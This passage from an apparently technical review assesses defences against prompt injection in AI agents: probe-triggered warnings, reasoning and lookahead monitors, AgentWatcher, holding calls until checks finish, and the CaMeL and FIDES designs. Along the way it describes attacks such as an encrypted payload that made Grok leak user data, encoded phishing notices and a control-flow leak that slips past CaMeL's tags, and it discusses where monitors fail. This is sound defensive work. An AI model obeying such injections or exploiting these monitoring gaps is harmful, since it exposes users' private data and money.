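If the agent decodes something, the result needs the same screening as any other untrusted text. So does anything else that a program computes from untrusted text, such as a file it unpacks or a sentence it assembles from pieces on several pages. Many systems are likely to miss this because the result comes from the agent's own code interpreter and not from the web. In Adversa's attack on Grok, the decoded text was the first thing that an ordinary text classifier could have judged. A developer can add this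 check by labelling outside text as untrusted and having every tool result that depends on it inherit the label.

Screening again can produce false alarms because program output often looks unlike the prose on which classifiers train. Liu's results show how many false alarms an unfamiliar format can cause. The agent also has to wait for each check. If it reads 40 tool outputs and the guard takes a tenth of a second for each, the user waits four seconds longer. With a large model that takes three seconds per check, the wait is two minutes. A developer could reserve the slower guard for decoded text and for outputs that the fast one cannot clearly classify.

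Screening the content again does not help when an agent decodes a simple cipher without using a tool. Unless the guard decoded or quarantined the encoded block when it arrived, protection then depends on what the agent is allowed to do next.

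## Guards that act after reading and before the effect

After an agent has read a payload, a guard can still influence its reasoning, stop the action it proposes or limit what any action can do. The guard may have little time to do this, especially if the agent acts without reasoning first.

### A warning triggered by a probe

Dong and colleagues used their probes as a defence. Just before each response, the probe uses the model's hidden state to estimate the probability that the agent has met an injection. If the probability is above 0.5, the program writes a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. The program keeps adding the warning for the next three turns.

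The warning comes before the agent has fully decided what to do. Jia and colleagues recommended intervening at this point but did not test this.

Dong and colleagues tested the defence in eight of AgentDojo's hardest settings and on ordinary tasks with no injection. The table gives their results in percent.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the triggered warning | Ordinary tasks completed, no warning | Warning at every turn | Triggered warning |
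|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 2.9 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 → 3.2 | 50.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 → 3.0 | 93.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 → 0.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 → 7.0 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 → 0.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

The triggered warning lowered ordinary task completion by at most 5.6 points. Each completion rate comes from 291 runs, so differences of three or four points could be chance. A warning at every turn lowered completion by ten points or more on five of the six models, which is the main argument for using a probe. False alarms also do less damage than in a guard that blocks pages, because they only add an unnecessary warning to the reasoning.

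The model still has to act on the warning. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time whether the probe triggered the warning or the warning was always present. Most of the remaining failures therefore probably came from the model following the injected instructions despite the warning, and a better probe would not help much.

A simpler defence did nearly as well on some models. Dong and colleagues attached a safety reminder to every tool result, which requires no access to hidden states. This cut attack success to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma-4-31B, with a similar loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but left it at 18.2% on Qwen3-8B. All these attacks were fixed in advance. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attackers who could revise their wording defeated other prompt-based defences, and such attackers might defeat these defences too.

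### Monitors that read the reasoning

A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning as it appears and stop the run if the agent seems about to obey an injection. Jia and colleagues measured how well this works on the states from which reruns ended differently.

The researchers compared a run that obeyed with a run that resisted from the same starting point, and recorded how often the monitor gave the obeying run the higher score. A monitor that reads only the context would get a result of 0.5, because both runs have the same context. To estimate the best achievable result, they reused the four continuations drawn from each cut in the reasoning and ranked the runs by how many of these obeyed.

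This ceiling was 0.78 for Qwen3-8B after 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks. Even an ideal monitor would therefore rank about one pair in five wrongly, because the reasoning so far does not fully determine what the agent will do. If the monitor stopped every run that looked risky, it would stop some that would have ended safely.

| What the monitor reads | Monitor | Shortfall from the ceiling | Comparisons with a statistically clear shortfall |
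|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-4o; DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning | 0.09 to 0.28 | 15 of 15 |
| Reasoning | GPT-5; Claude Opus 4.8; DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning | 0.03 to 0.17 | 3 of 18 |
| Simulated calls | GPT-5 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0 of 9 |
| Simulated calls | Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.03 to 0.06 | 1 of 9 |
| Simulated calls | GPT-4o | 0.17 to 0.38 | 9 of 9 |

On banking tasks, the weaker monitors were close to guessing after 30% of the reasoning, with scores of 0.50 and 0.53. They could partly tell which situations were dangerous, but not which runs were likely to comply. They often misread the evidence they had. Halfway through the reasoning, both gave low scores to 9 of the 33 runs that were already certain to obey the injection, although the reasoning in 7 of those 9 discussed it. When DeepSeek had to predict the agent's next call before giving a score, its shortfall on banking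 tasks fell from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11, so better prompting may fix part of the problem.

The stronger monitors did much better, but they can't detect anything the agent doesn't write down. In the run where the agent changed the account password without first mentioning a password, every reasoning monitor gave a score near zero.

The researchers also told all the reasoning monitors what the injected instruction was, which a deployed monitor would not know. On messaging tasks, the stronger monitors scored 0.77 to 0.78 after 256 tokens of reasoning. On banking tasks, they needed 1,024 tokens to score above 0.8, and the median reasoning was only 1,432 tokens long.

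### Simulating the next action

The lookahead monitor in the table's last three rows judges what the agent would do next. It has the agent continue several times from its current reasoning, and a judge examines the tool calls in each continuation. The judge receives the user's request and the tool output but is not told which instruction was planted. In the password run, the lookahead judges were almost certain that the agent would obey the planted instruction.

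Jia and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the same four continuations that the judge examined. GPT-5's tiny shortfall therefore mainly shows that it can recognise a planted call, and is weaker evidence of how well four continuations predict a run. GPT-4o failed to recognise planted calls, but its shortfall dropped to at most 0.06 when the researchers told it what the injection was.

With four continuations, each check requires four partial runs and four judgements, while a monitor that reads the reasoning makes only one judgement. To catch an agent that would obey only several steps later, the continuations must also carry out their tool calls, which requires a safe copy of every service the agent uses. Judging only the calls in the current step avoids the need for these copies, but even with GPT-5 this method fell clearly short of the ceiling in three of nine comparisons. Many commercial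 models also don't let outside developers read the reasoning or restart the model partway through it.

### Tracing an action back to its source

AgentWatcher, the monitor that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, waits until the agent has proposed an action and then looks for the text that led to it. It uses a model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. Let Aᵢ be the average attention from the tokens of the proposed action to token i of the outside text. AgentWatcher scores every stretch of ten tokens:

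S(i) = (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁ + … + Aᵢ₊₉) / 10

It extends each stretch to include the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, then takes the three highest-scoring stretches that don't overlap. A small monitor model therefore reads at most 630 tokens of the context, however long the context is. The monitor also receives the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. Under one rule, an instruction is not an injection if it leads to an action the task requires. The monitor explains its verdict briefly and copies out any injection it finds.

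On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Tracing contributed little to this result, because the monitor did about as well when it read the whole context. Tracing helped more with some long documents. In a code completion test, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

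Wang and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the monitor, including automated searches that revised the injection. None succeeded more than 9% of the time, but these tests used code completion, not agents. AgentWatcher can mistake a merely unusual request for an attack. While an agent was buying pencils for its user, the monitor flagged a harmless email in which a friend asked the user to buy her a light bulb with her account.

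AgentWatcher traces actions only to outside text, so if the model has solved a simple cipher in its reasoning, the highlighted passage may contain only ciphertext. The monitor would then have to decode it again.

### Holding a call until the check finishes

An attack is easiest to recognise once the agent has written the harmful call. In Jia and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished planted calls from requested ones with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Jia and colleagues conclude that a guard at this point is accurate but leaves no time to intervene.

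That is true of a guard that only raises an alarm. An alarm prevents harm only if

time to check + time to respond < time until the effect

AgentWatcher's check takes 8.2 seconds on average. If it runs alongside a payment that goes through one second after the agent requests it, the alarm comes about seven seconds after the money has gone. The program can prevent this by holding the request until the check finishes. A guard that holds requests doesn't need to detect an attack early, so it can wait until the evidence is clearest.

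An agent that makes 40 calls would spend about five and a half minutes waiting for AgentWatcher. To reduce this delay, Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. A developer's list of risky actions has to include some that look like reading. Adversa's attack on Grok sent out the user's data in a request to open a web page.

The program must also be able to hold the call, which may not be possible for tools that run on the model provider's servers. Even an AUC of 0.97 leaves some false alarms, so someone has to decide what happens when the guard rejects a call. The agent could try another approach, or the user could approve the call.

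### Holding a reply until the check finishes

The same reasoning applies to text. If the harm is that someone reads a decoded phishing notice, the effect begins when the notice appears on the screen. A program can prevent this by checking the complete reply before showing it. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds to write, so the user would wait eight seconds plus the time for the check before seeing any text.

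Many services instead display text as the model writes it. A checker running alongside the stream has to assess unfinished text, and the opening of a forged security notice may look ordinary. Even if the program holds back a short buffer, the user may have read most of the notice before the checker reaches a link at the end. The checker can still block the link if it reacts at once, so a short buffer may be enough when most of the danger is in a link, but not when the whole passage is harmful.

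A developer could hold replies only in runs where the agent has decoded something, and stream all other replies. But they should always hold text that another program will act on, because that program can act on the first line before the last one arrives.

The checker has to look for the payload itself, whether or not the agent warns against it. It should also stop unexplained blocks of unreadable text, such as Gemini's encrypted answer.

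### Planning without reading untrusted text

Every guard so far depends on a model recognising that something is wrong. Other designs limit what an injection can achieve even when recognition fails. They build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a model that never reads untrusted text does the planning and calls the tools, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

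CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the meeting time in Anna's latest email and send it to Ben.

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the time and sends it to Ben.
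2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, which the planner never reads.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a value for the meeting time.
4. The interpreter tags that value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

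If Anna's email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the quarantined model may well follow it. But it can only return the wrong meeting time, because the program has no line that sends passwords.

The planner has to write code for data it has never seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a description of the exact format of every tool's output, while ordinary agents can work out the format as they go. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

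Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. On new attack cases by Chang and colleagues, CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a model to detect injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. All the rates in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. The difference in completed tasks is too large to be due to chance.

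### Leaks through program structure

CaMeL's tags can also miss information that leaks through the structure of a program. Garby and colleagues give an example in which an injection tries to reveal whether a customer's balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email directly under that condition. But suppose the program starts with two public variables, "rich" and "temporary", both set to true, and then does the following:

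- if the balance is above the threshold, set "temporary" to false
- if "temporary" is still true, set "rich" to false
- if "rich" is still true, send an email

For a wealthy customer, the program skips the second line. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so "rich" still counts as public and the email goes out. The attacker learns about the balance from the email's arrival.

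Garby and colleagues built a language for agents in which every value keeps its label, and proved its security properties with a proof checker. An agent written in it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 banking runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks.

### FIDES and labels of origin

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a less rigid design from Microsoft. Its planner works step by step like an ordinary agent and has access to some tool results.

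Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

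When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then its whole context becomes untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping the planner's context clean allows more flexible rules on its later calls.

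Before each tool call, the program applies two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and each piece of information may go only to people on its list of readers.

Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner reads this answer, so the attacker can influence one bit of the planner's context. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A false answer could create an unwanted meeting but couldn't make the agent send money.

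Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the rules and none against FIDES with them. The zero partly reflects the setup, because they labelled as untrusted every type of data field that AgentDojo uses for injections. In a real system, somebody has to decide which sources to trust, and an attacker who can write to a trusted source gets past the rules.

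The cost was high. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. It completed 16 to 46 points fewer than an agent under no rules. A better model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid.

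### Labels that survive decoding

Origin labels are especially useful against encoded payloads, because text that a script decrypts from an untrusted page is still labelled untrusted. FIDES also labels everything a model writes according to the text the model has read, so the decoded text is labelled untrusted even when the model solves a cipher without a tool.

In Adversa's attack on Grok, a program that labels text by its source could have refused to send the user's data to an unknown address, whether or not the model or any filter recognised the attack. The encryption would not have helped the attacker, because the rule depends on the text's source, not its content.

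### A formal test of what an injection adds

It is hard to state exactly what such defences should guarantee. A rule that outsiders may learn nothing about the user's data would forbid many useful agents, including one that tells people when its user is free. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and guard but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

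In the formal definition, two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the first run contains σ₁ and the second σ₂, the attacker does the same thing in both, and the attacker observes different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for all such runs and secrets,

leak(r₁, r₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ there are reference runs v₁, v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂)

The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real ones, but the attacker may send the reference agent a different message.

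Suppose Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an order to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. This is acceptable under the definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the agent send a password reset code, that is a leak under the definition, because no message would make the reference agent reveal the code.

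The definition accepts an injected agent that reveals a secret number outright, even if the reference agent tells outsiders only whether their guess at the number is right. This is because, for any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol therefore gives a stricter version in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret.

### When to withdraw tools and ask for approval

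Dongol proved that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, the guard permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof holds for any plan, but it assumes that each injection makes a single call and that when the agent obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. The guard has to withdraw the tools early, because if the agent loses its sending tool only after reading an email, an injection in that email can use the tool first.

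An agent that has to answer emails can't give up its sending tool, so the user might approve each message instead. If the approval covers the next use of the tool, an injected call can use it to send private data before the intended reply goes out. If the user approves the exact message and recipient, an injected call can at most send what was already approved. This can still leak a little information, because an attacker who sees the approved message go out early can infer that the private data matched it.

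Dongol also examined the dual-LLM pattern. It leaks without tags, because the quarantined model can copy the user's notes into an answer that the agent then sends. A simple version with tags like CaMeL's is secure, but only because its guard also blocks the legitimate reply. A guard that blocks everything would satisfy relative security too, so that criterion has to be combined with a test of whether the agent can still do its job.

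The definition covers only leaks, so it excludes an injection that deletes a file without revealing anything. It also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. Most agents today, including Codex, choose each call after seeing the last result, so these proofs don't apply to them.

### Harm in the text itself

None of these designs does much to stop the encoded phishing notice on the invented page. A quarantined model could decode the notice and include it in its summary, and the planner could pass that summary to the user without reading it. The user would then receive the phishing link even though the notice never entered the planner's context and no tool call broke a rule.

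Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as having no consequences, and the rules in FIDES apply only to tool calls. They reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful and excluded those that changed only the wording of a text, so their count of zero successful attacks does not cover harm done through text alone. They also note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Wang and colleagues point out a similar gap in CaMeL, whose policy for sending email controls who receives a message and who may read its contents. The policy would allow an injection to add a phishing advertisement to a message that the user wanted to send.

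Showing a reply can also cause an outside action. If the reply contains an image stored on the attacker's server, displaying it sends a request to that server, and the image's address can carry private data. Dongol assumes in the proofs that this cannot happen. A developer can make this assumption true by blocking outside images in replies or by treating each one as a tool call.

Labels could also help with replies. Costa and colleagues mention that a program can check its rules before the agent responds, as well as before it calls a tool. The program could then disable links in any part of a reply that came from untrusted text, or display that part as a quotation. It couldn't remove all untrusted text, because a user who asks for a summary of a web page wants to know what the page says. If the page contains an article and a phishing notice, the labels show that both came from the page, but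 not which is dangerous. Something still has to recognise the notice before the reply is delivered to block it and let the article through.
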